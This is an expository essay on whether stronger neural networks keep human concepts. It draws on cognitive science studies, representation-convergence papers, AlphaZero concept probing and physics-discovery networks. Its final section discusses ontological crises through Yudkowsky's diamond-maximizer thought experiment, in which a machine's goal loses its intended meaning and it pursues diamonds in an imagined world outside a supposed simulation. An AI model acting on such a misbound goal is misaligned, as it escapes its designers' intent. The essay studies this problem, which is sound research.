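Several brain-imaging studies have looked for a conflict between science and intuition. Kevin Dunbar and colleagues (2007) showed people films of two balls of different sizes falling. Some participants correctly judged that it was natural for the balls to fall together, yet showed increased activity in the *anterior cingulate cortex*, a region involved in detecting errors and conflicts. Steve Masson and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern when physics experts evaluated electric circuits that looked right but couldn't work. Geneviève Allaire-Duquette and colleagues (2021) scanned 25 people with doctorates in physics as they judged naive scientific ideas. The physicists were slower and less accurate on these ideas than on matched statements, and regions at the front of their brains were more active.

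Researchers often conclude that physicists *inhibit*, or suppress, their old intuitions. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* is more cautious, linking the brain activity to inhibition only with the word "presumably". The scans measure changes in blood oxygen rather than suppression itself, and the same regions also respond to difficulty and uncertainty. Suppose a region is unusually active in 80 per cent of tasks that require inhibition and 40 per cent of those that don't. If we had put the probability of inhibition at one in two, seeing the activity would raise it only to two in three.

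The scans also can't show what is being suppressed, which might be an old theory, an association or just a tempting answer. A more direct test would check whether an intuitive idea is harder to use immediately after someone has overridden it, an effect psychologists call *negative priming*.

### Doctors who stop mentioning the biology

Medical students often learn how the body works in detail before they diagnose many patients, and later develop coarser concepts for use in the clinic. Henny Boshuizen and Henk Schmidt studied this in 1992 by asking medical students and experienced family doctors to think aloud while diagnosing a case of pancreatitis. The doctors referred to biological processes less than advanced students did, but showed a deeper knowledge of the biology when they explained the case afterwards.

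Boshuizen and Schmidt called this *knowledge encapsulation*. With practice, doctors condense a chain of causes into a single clinical concept. A student who reads about a drug user with a fever might reason that a dirty needle let bacteria into the blood and that the immune system's reaction caused the fever. An experienced doctor might think "sepsis" and start looking for the source of the infection. If the case doesn't fit the pattern, the doctor can go back to the chain of causes.

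"Sepsis" summarises a more detailed description, much as temperature summarises the motion of molecules. Nobody could work out the whole chain of causes in a particular patient from the word alone, but a doctor who remembers the biology can use the word to recall the likely causes. This differs from cases where people keep an early concept after learning a better one, because here the coarse concept is the new one and the detailed theory is still available.

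The evidence doesn't prove that doctors use their biological knowledge in routine diagnosis, because they could diagnose without it and still use it to explain the diagnosis afterwards. Vimla Patel, David Evans and Guy Groen argued in 1989 that clinical and biological knowledge are largely separate, and that doctors draw on biology mainly when they have to explain something. But an experiment by Nicole Woods, Lee Brooks and Geoffrey Norman (2005) suggests that biology does help with diagnosis. They taught some students what causes the symptoms of several disorders, and taught others which symptoms go with which disorder. Both groups diagnosed cases about equally well immediately afterwards, but after a week the students who had learned the causes did better.

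### Choosing a concept for the task

A person who holds several sets of concepts has to choose which to use. Shtulman and Young tried to influence this choice by showing 100 students images between statements. Students who saw scientific images, such as force diagrams before statements about weight, answered more accurately than those who saw dumbbells and scales or no images, but they were no faster overall. The scientific images may have reminded students of the right concept. However, the improvement wasn't reliably larger for counterintuitive statements than for intuitive ones, so the images may also have made students more careful in general.

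Experts' work also affects which categories they use. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 kinds of tree by how good an example of a tree each one was. Novices favoured familiar trees, while experts favoured tall trees that weren't weedy. Neither group gave the most average trees the highest ratings. The two groups could agree on what was a tree and still organise the category differently.

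Douglas Medin and colleagues had found larger differences in 1997, when they compared botanists who classify trees, workers who maintain parks and people who design or plant landscapes. The botanists and maintenance workers both grouped trees mainly by biological features, though they weighted some features differently. The landscapers grouped trees by their uses, such as planting along streets, and these groups cut across the botanical ones.

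Medin and colleagues then asked the experts to judge which trees were likely to share an unfamiliar biological property. The botanists' and maintenance workers' answers matched how they had sorted the trees earlier, but the landscapers' answers depended more on whether the trees belonged to the same genus, such as oak or maple. The landscapers were using both kinds of category, for different purposes, although their sorting alone might have suggested that they had replaced biological categories with practical ones.

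## Measurements on neural networks of increasing capability

Researchers can record a neural network's internal activity directly, whereas psychologists mostly have to infer people's categories from what they say and do. Researchers can also repeat the measurement on larger and more accurate networks to test whether stronger networks have concepts that people recognise.

### Olah's curve

The prediction is a second-hand conjecture. The 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes a graph that Olah liked to use. At the time, Olah led a team at OpenAI that studied the inner workings of neural networks. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation and not necessarily what Olah believed.

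The graph shows how easily people can understand models of increasing strength. The simplest models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand because each coefficient shows how much one input matters. Somewhat stronger models are harder, supposedly because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused ones instead. As capacity grows further, the concepts become crisper and the models easier to understand. Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected the trend to reverse around human level, as models moved to concepts that are still crisp but "quite alien".

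An alien concept could refine a human one or replace it, and the curve doesn't show which. Hubinger also suspected that the curve's final fall depends on the interpreter being an unaided human.

Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel tested part of the curve in 2023. They showed people images that strongly activate one unit of a network and images that barely activate it, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine image networks, people did no better on larger networks or on those trained on more data. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than InceptionV1, and the latest seemed harder. Either image networks had already passed the peak or there was no peak. But a network can spread one concept over many units, so single units may be the wrong thing to measure.

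### How to compare two networks

A network represents each input as a long list of numbers. The tenth number in one network doesn't correspond to the tenth in another, so researchers compare how the two networks arrange the same set of inputs.

*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* measures whether they put the same inputs close together. If N_A(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in network A, the score is the average over all inputs of

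|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

It is 1 if the neighbours always match, and about k/n by chance when there are n inputs.

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) uses every pair of inputs at once. For each network, researchers make a table K of the similarities between all pairs, centre it, and calculate

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖),

which works like a correlation between the two tables.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, rank such measures by strength. If two networks have the same distances between all items, each item must also have the same nearest neighbours in both, but networks can have the same neighbours with different distances. For example, two networks might both put cats near dogs and cars near lorries, but one might place the animals slightly further from the vehicles than from each other, and the other a hundred times further.

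None of these scores measures recoverability. They are symmetric, but a new description can determine an old one without being determined by it. Suppose 10,000 photographs fall into 100 equal categories. An old network separates the categories but arranges the photographs within each one at random. A new network separates the same categories and also arranges the photographs within each one by pose. The new network refines the old one, and the category can be recovered exactly from its representation. But with k = 10, a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in each network come from the 99 others in its category, and on average the two networks share only about one of them. The score is therefore about 0.10, whereas with k = 99 it would be 1.

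A high alignment score doesn't show that either network uses what they share. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the score also depends on the inputs researchers choose.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with the pictures and sentences in the training data corresponding to the shadows of real things that the prisoners see.

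Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that could do more tasks represented photographs more similarly to one another. They then gave image networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that the image networks represented as similar. They argued that this convergence happens because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

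They also derived convergence in an idealised world where each event produces exactly one picture and one caption. A network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. Under mild conditions, the inner product of its best representations f(a) and f(b) is

log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant.

If snow and skis occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, the first term is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Pictures and captions of the same events have the same frequencies, so the image and language networks end up with the same inner products.

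Huh and colleagues suggested that the information two kinds of data share limits how similar their representations can become. Real captions leave out most of a picture, and no photograph shows "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example a reviewer gave them. Their highest score between image and language networks was 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether this meant strong or weak agreement. In the example with 100 categories, perfect agreement about the categories gave a score of only 0.10.

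### Corrections for the size of the model

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons. CKA's chance level rises with the ratio of list length to number of inputs, which was eight in some of these comparisons. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could match by luck.

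To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and recalculated the best match many times. This gave a threshold τ that unrelated data would exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

where s is the original score, or zero if s is below τ. If a small model scores 0.40 and its threshold is 0.30, its corrected score is 0.14. A large model with a score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.45 gets only 0.09, so an apparent rise becomes a fall.

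Across 204 pairs of image and language networks, the correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between neighbour overlap and language ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement of inputs.

Shi and colleagues reply that the correction itself can remove the trend. The threshold for the best match is set by the pair of layers with the highest chance level, and in some families of models this threshold rises at least as fast as the score. They measured how CKA with image networks changes with model size in four families of language models. In the table, 1 means a steady rise and −1 a steady fall.

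| Family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues chose the layers in advance and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. But at the middle layers of BLOOMZ, a simpler normalisation of the data turned rising trends in both CKA and neighbour overlap into almost perfectly falling ones. The trends for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also rest on only three model sizes each. It is therefore unsettled whether overall arrangements converge, and even the trend in neighbour overlap depends on choices that have little to do with the networks.

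### Agreement on categories but not on details

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured how far an input's ten nearest neighbours in an image network overlap with its ten nearest in a language model. When they increased the comparison set from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Ten neighbours are about the nearest 1 per cent of 1,024 pictures, but a far smaller share of 15 million. When they compared the nearest 1 per cent each time, the overlap stayed stable.

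Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the change of scale, because ten neighbours out of millions are much closer together than ten out of a thousand. Koepke and colleagues would agree that the test became finer, and they think the result matters for that reason. On the larger sets, pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. In one of their illustrations, the image network matches a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches it with a car of the same make. The two networks share the category "car", but their subdivisions of it cut across each other.

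To test whether the captions had left out too much, Koepke and colleagues wrote longer ones, of up to 500 words, with the help of an AI system. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the distances between pictures, image and language networks reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two image networks. The language models' orderings of pictures within a category closely matched one another, so their disagreement with the image networks wasn't just noise.

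They also tested whether the original trend continued in 55 language models, including recent ones. The trend partly held when they measured ability by text prediction or common-sense completion. But models that scored higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge did not match the image network better.

### Shared designs and shared data

Networks may also resemble one another because engineers build them in similar ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured the similarity between language models and found an average CKA of 0.864 with random weights, before training, and 0.612 after training. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data rather than to a common model of reality.

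The random networks show that a high score doesn't require learning. But they don't show where the trained networks' similarity came from, because training could destroy one kind of similarity while creating another.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tried to separate the two with a measure that also tests what a network does with its representations. For each word, they found the direction in a layer's activity that most increases the network's tendency to produce that word. They then compared how 23 language models from five families arrange these directions for 1,456 words. The average CKA in late layers was 0.78, compared with 0.57 when they randomised the layers but kept each model's trained output vocabulary, so the trained layers account for some of the agreement. The agreement rose with model size up to about a billion parameters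 and then levelled off.

The effects of training data and architecture are hard to separate because the two usually vary together. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three models of the usual design had higher CKA with one another than with FLAN-T5, which processes text in both directions. Architecture predicted this similarity better than developer or training data did. But neighbour overlap showed no such difference, and FLAN-T5 also had a different training objective.

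### Likeness to humans

Networks could converge on one another without becoming more like people. In 2022, Thomas Fel and colleagues compared 84 image classifiers with records of which parts of a picture people rely on to recognise an object. The more accurate classifiers relied on parts less like those people used. In 2023, Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that as classifiers became more accurate, they got worse at predicting how neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects, respond to pictures.

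This looks like the falling end of Olah's curve, but both teams reversed the decline by also training networks to attend to the parts of an image that people use. The networks became more like humans without losing accuracy, so greater accuracy didn't require strategies less like people's.

Another measure moved in the opposite direction. Psychologists and computer scientists test whether people and networks identify objects by shape or texture, using pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People go by shape about 96 per cent of the time, whereas most older networks did so only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported 87 per cent for a network with 22 billion parameters.

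Language models give mixed results too. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives from the Platonic hypothesis the prediction that larger and more capable models should match brain activity better, if brains share the representation that networks are converging on. In 2023, Richard Antonello and colleagues had found that larger models are better at predicting brain scans of people listening to stories. In the same year, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that larger models are worse at predicting how long people spend reading each word. They suggested that the larger models have memorised so much text that they predict names and rare words better than people do.

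Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) compared language models' categories with those in classic psychology experiments, including Rosch's. The models formed broad categories much like people's, but they were poor at reproducing finer judgements, such as people's view that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Larger models didn't reliably match people better. The study used representations of single words, so it may have missed distinctions that models make only in context.

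Image networks can have trouble with broad categories as well. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) found that the networks didn't capture all the levels at which people organise objects, from fine distinctions to general ones. They trained a model to imitate human judgements of similarity and used it to adjust other image networks. The adjusted networks matched people's judgements more closely and did better on several tasks, including some with unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

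Similarity to people therefore rises or falls with capability, depending on whether researchers compare attention, brain activity, reading times or categories. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of 2026.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

A large network and a small one often differ in their training as well as their capacity. *Sparse autoencoders* allow a cleaner comparison. These are small networks that describe another network's activity using a dictionary of *features*, only a few of which are active at once. If x is the activity in one layer, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction and fᵢ is the strength of feature i, a common version minimises

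‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises using many features. Researchers can train dictionaries of several sizes on the same network, so that only the observer's capacity changes.

In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that features *split* as the dictionary grows. In one small language model, a dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data in letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three: one mainly for the digits, one mainly for the letters, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. This resembles refinement, because each of the three still indicates base64.

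But a larger dictionary can also leave gaps in a general feature, a problem David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may be active for most such words but not for "short", because "short" has its own feature, which has *absorbed* part of the general one. The penalty on feature strength encourages this. Suppose "short" needs two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Two separate features add 2 to the penalty, while one combined feature adds √2, about 1.4, and reconstructs the activity equally well.

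The dictionary as a whole still determines whether a word starts with S, but anyone who relied on the "starts with S" feature alone would miss the exceptions.

Patrick Leask and colleagues (2025) distinguished features that add information from those that only re-express what a smaller sparse autoencoder has already captured. They inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction because they captured information the smaller one had missed. Others could replace similar existing features. The team also trained a second autoencoder on the features, which broke a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that sparse autoencoders don't find a single basic set of units.

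Bart Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reduced absorption by training nested dictionaries, in which the first features must reconstruct the activity without the later ones. The full dictionary then reconstructs the activity slightly less accurately, much like a quantiser whose first cut is chosen to suit later ones.

For Olah's curve, this means a human concept may seem to vanish from a stronger network when it has only split, merged with others, or been missed because it appears at a dictionary size between those tested. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to check whether several features together determine the concept.

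### The world or human text

Nearly all these language models learned from text that people wrote, so they might agree because they share human concepts. When Murphy and Brostow removed the effects of how often words occur together and of a standard set of word representations based on those counts, agreement between language models fell only from 0.78 to 0.72. But text contains much more structure than these counts capture, so the result doesn't rule out a shared human source.

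They also compared language models with image classifiers that had never seen text. They took a language model's direction for a word, applied a rotation fitted on other words, and added the result to a classifier's activity. This increased the odds of the matching class about twentyfold. On a logarithmic scale, the effect was less than a quarter as large as that of the classifier's own direction, and about two-thirds of it also raised the scores of related classes. The labels could have introduced human concepts, since people chose the 1,000 classes and sorted the training photographs into them. Image networks trained without labels resembled language models in their activity, but not in how that activity affected their outputs.

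*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studies models that learn how a visual environment changes. For several pairs of good models, a simple mapping from one to the other preserved the ability to plan, though differences in architecture limited the match. This comes closer to testing whether models converge on the world. However, its method, DINO World Model, normally starts with image features that another network learned from photographs, and people decided what to photograph.

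Agreement between networks would be more informative where human text is misleading. Suppose we train language models on texts that nearly always call whales fish, and train other networks on DNA sequences, which place whales among the mammals. If stronger language models increasingly grouped whales with mammals, using only indirect clues such as descriptions of breathing and nursing, that would suggest they were converging on how the world is. If they grouped whales with fish more firmly instead, they would be converging on how the texts describe it. Researchers could also train networks of different designs on unlabeled infrared or sonar recordings, although people would still choose where to point the sensors.

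## Studies of systems that exceed human skill in one domain

DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger at chess than any person by playing only against itself. It never saw a human game, so it can't have copied any human concepts it contains. That makes it a better test than language models, which learn from text that people wrote. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which estimates who is winning and which moves look promising, with a search that explores possible continuations.

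### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in the network. They took some from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had turned ideas such as king safety into formulas, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player has a fork. For each concept c, at each layer and stage of training, they fitted a *linear probe*:

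c ≈ w·z + b.

Here z is the layer's activity, a list of 16,384 numbers, and w and b are the probe's weights. A penalty on the weights forced the probe to rely on only a few of those numbers. The team then tested each probe on new positions from human games.

Many concepts were easy to read from the network with probes. They began to be readable at around 32,000 of the million training steps, and a second training run gave very similar results. After 64,000 steps, a probe halfway through the network could account for more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. McGrath and colleagues also used the concepts to predict the network's own estimate of who was winning. Early in training, that estimate depended mainly on material, the value of each side's pieces. King safety and mobility became important much later.

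The probes show whether training has put a concept into a form that a simple calculation can read. They don't measure whether the concept can be recovered at all, because the network's input already determines every concept.

A probe may also have found something that usually accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. Altering the concept would help check this, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, removing the queen to prevent its capture would also put the king in check.

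In 12 of the positions where the probe was most wrong about Stockfish's score, it was too favourable to White. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish searches further during exchanges of pieces, so its scoring formula can ignore a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. The two programs therefore need slightly different concepts of a good position.

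### Concepts that fade in later layers

Probes for threats and for Stockfish's more elaborate measures of material were most accurate in AlphaZero's early layers and much less accurate in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these concepts in intermediate steps, then either discards them or stores them in a form that a linear probe can't read. A simple difference in piece counts, by contrast, became easier to read in later layers.

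Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in another network, which plays at grandmaster level without search. They probed for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are squares where enemy pawns can't easily drive a knight away. Their best probes were about 80 to 85 per cent accurate for well-defined concepts in early layers, but accuracy typically fell to 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18.

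The researchers conclude that the model becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable. But they compared layers of one network rather than weaker and stronger networks, so the result doesn't test Olah's curve. The last layers may be less human-like because they have to produce a move and may not need to keep the reasons for it.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The best type of probe, trained on ordinary chess, lost 4 to 11 percentage points. They take this as evidence that the network memorised patterns. However, a probe fitted to ordinary positions may fail on unusual ones even if the network represents the concept in both. Probes trained only on Chess960 also did poorly, but they had just 40 positions per concept.

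### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

These probes can find only concepts that people have already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has but human players lack.

They started from AlphaZero's search, which prefers one sequence of moves and rejects others. Let z⁺ be a layer's activity after t moves of the preferred sequence, and z⁻ its activity after t moves of a worse one. They looked for a vector v that satisfies

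v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ for every t,

and among all such vectors they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size. The vector then stands for something that the preferred plan has more of at every step. Reversing the inequality finds something that the plan avoids. Other positions in which AlphaZero's preferred plan passes the same test serve as examples of the concept.

Many of these vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the team filtered them in two ways:

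- *Teachability*: they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in the example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.
- *Novelty*: they tried to reconstruct each vector from patterns of network activity in human games, and then from the same number of patterns in AlphaZero's games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1 per cent of what was left.

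Fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates survived both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
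| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But by the usual formula, those counts and that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

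The experiment also had no control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned to look for stranger moves in general, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. The researchers did run this comparison with earlier versions of AlphaZero, which improved much more after training on examples of a concept than after training on random positions.

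The study also doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the teachability filter removed most candidates before any grandmaster saw them. It may have removed some because they were too familiar rather than too alien. The novelty filter compares games, not what players know, so it could pass an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom play.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn near the king, then retreats the bishop. A few moves later it gives up its queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. The sacrifice works only because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the square where AlphaZero later retreats it.

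Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, so this concept looks more like a new combination of old ones than a replacement for them. But Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common, or whether their own descriptions fully capture that concept.

### Rewritten variables and lost ones

An unfamiliar variable may express human variables in another form, or it may leave out a distinction that people make. Physicists usually describe a swinging pendulum by its angle θ and angular velocity ω. In suitable units, a network could store θ + ω and θ − ω instead. Neither has an everyday name, but together they determine θ and ω exactly.

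Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, mention the pendulum's kinetic and potential energy as another possible pair of state variables. These quantities are familiar, but they are the same whether the pendulum is on the left or the right, and whether it is swinging clockwise or anticlockwise, so knowing both leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the angle and velocity. We therefore can't judge from a variable's familiarity whether it preserves human distinctions.

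Chen and colleagues wanted a computer to find such variables from video without any knowledge of physics. They filmed or simulated nine systems, from a pendulum to a flame. Each frame contained 49,152 numbers, though two variables are enough to describe a pendulum. They trained a network to predict the next frames from a compressed code, then estimated how many independent variables the code contained.

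To do this, they counted how many codes lay within a small distance r of a given one. Doubling r doubles the count if the codes lie along a curve and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. In general, the count grows as rᵈ, where d is the number of variables. The estimates of d were accurate for every system whose true number of variables was known. A second network then compressed each code into the estimated number of variables.

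These variables were often hard to interpret. In 2022, Chen said that two of the four variables for a double pendulum, which has one arm hanging from another, roughly matched the angles of the arms. The team couldn't match the other two to any quantity they tried. An experimenter can still recover the arms' angles and velocities, because the networks can turn the four variables back into pairs of video frames, and both quantities can be measured from those frames to the extent that they are accurate.

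*Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) tests the relation more directly by calculating the mutual information between a network's variables and human ones, and by checking how well a formula connects them. Mutual information can be misleading when variables are compared only one pair at a time. If θ and ω are independent and have the same normal distribution, θ + ω gives only half a bit of information about θ, even though θ + ω and θ − ω together determine θ exactly.

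The chess probes avoid this problem by combining many numbers, but they can only take a weighted sum. A low score could therefore mean that a layer has lost the concept or that it encodes it in a more complicated way. Schut and colleagues didn't test whether AlphaZero's new concepts preserve human ones.

### Rediscovering the Copernican angles

*Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018) gave a network called SciNet 3,665 simulated weekly observations of the Sun and Mars from Earth, about as many as Copernicus could have made in his lifetime. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards. The researchers required SciNet to store variables that changed over time in a very simple way. It stored combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun, even though its data contained only angles seen from Earth.

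*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeated the task with a method that also learns how the variables change, and again found two combinations that changed at constant speeds. If φ_E and φ_M are the angles of Earth and Mars around the Sun, the stored variables have the form

u = aφ_E + bφ_M and v = cφ_E + dφ_M.

We can recover both angles as long as ad and bc differ. Copernicus's own pair is no simpler than the alternatives, because on circular orbits Earth moves about 0.99 degrees a day and Mars about 0.52, so any fixed combination of the two also changes at a constant rate.

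We can calculate Ptolemy's Earth-based description of the planets from the newer, Sun-centred one. For Mars, we can also do the reverse if the orbits are circles of known size, because Earth is inside Mars's orbit and a line of sight from Earth crosses that orbit only once. For Venus, a line of sight usually crosses the orbit at a nearer and a farther point, so the Sun-centred description distinguishes two positions that lie in the same direction from Earth.

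The experiment shows that Sun-centred variables suit an observer that prefers steady change. But people chose that preference, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would find these variables without it.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, tests whether a network that predicts orbits well has learned Newtonian mechanics. The researchers use an *inductive bias probe*, in which they give a trained network a little information about a new task and examine how it extrapolates. If the network has organised its knowledge around Newton's theory, it should extrapolate easily to the forces on the planets.

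The network predicted the planets' paths very accurately, but when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its force predictions, they got a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that this happened even with a network about the size of GPT-2, an early language model, and as many as 20 billion tokens (units of training data).

*From Kepler to Newton* contrasts Newton's laws with Kepler's geometrical description of orbits, which predicts where a planet will go without explaining why. Yet Kepler's description determines the planet's acceleration. If an orbit has period T and its longest diameter is 2a, then at distance r from the Sun the acceleration is

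4π²a³/(T²r²).

The Earth's acceleration is about 0.006 metres per second squared. We could also estimate the acceleration from any three successive positions that a network predicts, although small errors in the positions would cause much larger errors in the acceleration. We may therefore be able to recover Newton's quantity from a network's predictions even if the network doesn't use it.

Vafa and colleagues found that models with better results on their probes also adapted better to new tasks that depend on the same world model. Testing orbit prediction alone would not reveal that difference.

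### Agreement between separately trained networks

*Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025) trained networks on problems in mechanics from different random starting points and compared the theories they learned. As the training data covered more kinds of physical system, the theories tended to converge, though the networks sometimes formed separate groups. The theories also tended to move from a *Hamiltonian* form, which uses positions and momenta, to a *Lagrangian* one, which uses positions and velocities.

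Physicists can usually convert either formulation into the other. For an ordinary particle of known mass m, momentum is p = mv, so a network that stores momentum and one that stores velocity make the same distinctions. Two networks can thus use different formulations without either lacking a concept the other has. The researchers also built their networks to express these kinds of theories, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between networks that could have described motion in any way.

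## Thought experiments and proposals about finding human concepts in a stronger system

Suppose a network stores an object's momentum, and we tell it to keep that number below 5. Further training then makes it store velocity instead. The same instruction now lets a 2-kilogram ball move twice as fast. A goal stated in the terms of a world model can therefore change its meaning when the model changes, even if the new model has lost no information. De Blanc (2011) named this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

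### A goal about diamonds

The best-known example comes from Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, in which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a machine with unlimited computing power that tries to make as much diamond as possible. He chose diamond because it seems easy to define as carbon atoms that each share electrons with four other carbon atoms.

Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what is inside them. The machine's world model has an entry for every atom, with a number for the element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The programmers can then define the goal as the number of type-6 entries that list exactly four other type-6 entries.

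Now the machine learns that atoms have nuclei made of protons and neutrons, and that carbon has several forms, called *isotopes*. Carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14 have six, seven and eight neutrons, but all have six protons. This is a refinement, because the number of protons always determines the old label. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* therefore defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. Yudkowsky calls rewriting the goal in the new terms *utility rebinding*.

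Even this easy case requires a decision. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so someone who wants diamond has to decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. People who knew only about atoms never faced that question. Arbital compares it with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. We can know everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the animal.

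In the second version of the example, atoms are no longer basic. Quantum field theory describes the world as fields, and particles as excitations of those fields, so a model based on it need not contain any entries of type 6. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if the machine could consider only universes made of basic atoms but still had to explain the results of quantum experiments. Its simplest explanation would be that a giant computer, itself made of basic atoms, was simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the machine's camera. The machine would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined world outside the simulation. Nobody can say what it would do, but it would have no reason to make diamonds in our world.

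The concept of carbon is still recoverable here, even though it seems to have been replaced. Physicists can in principle use the fields to work out where the nuclei are, much as they derive phonons from atoms. The machine fails because the programmers attached its goal to a kind of entry that a correct model doesn't contain. The concept would be lost only if the new physics stopped distinguishing carbon from other elements, and then the physics could no longer predict what burns or what bonds with what. A better predictor is unlikely to lose a concept that so many measurements depend on.

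Yudkowsky expects the problem to appear long before a machine discovers new physics, because a more efficient way of representing molecules would also change the entries in its model. He suggests several ways to connect the goal to the new model. The machine could search the model for anything with the right structure, such as objects that have six identical parts and bond with four similar objects. It could look for whatever causes pictures that people have labelled "diamond". It could also ask its programmers when the candidates differ, but it would first have to find the programmers in a model that may have no entry for people.

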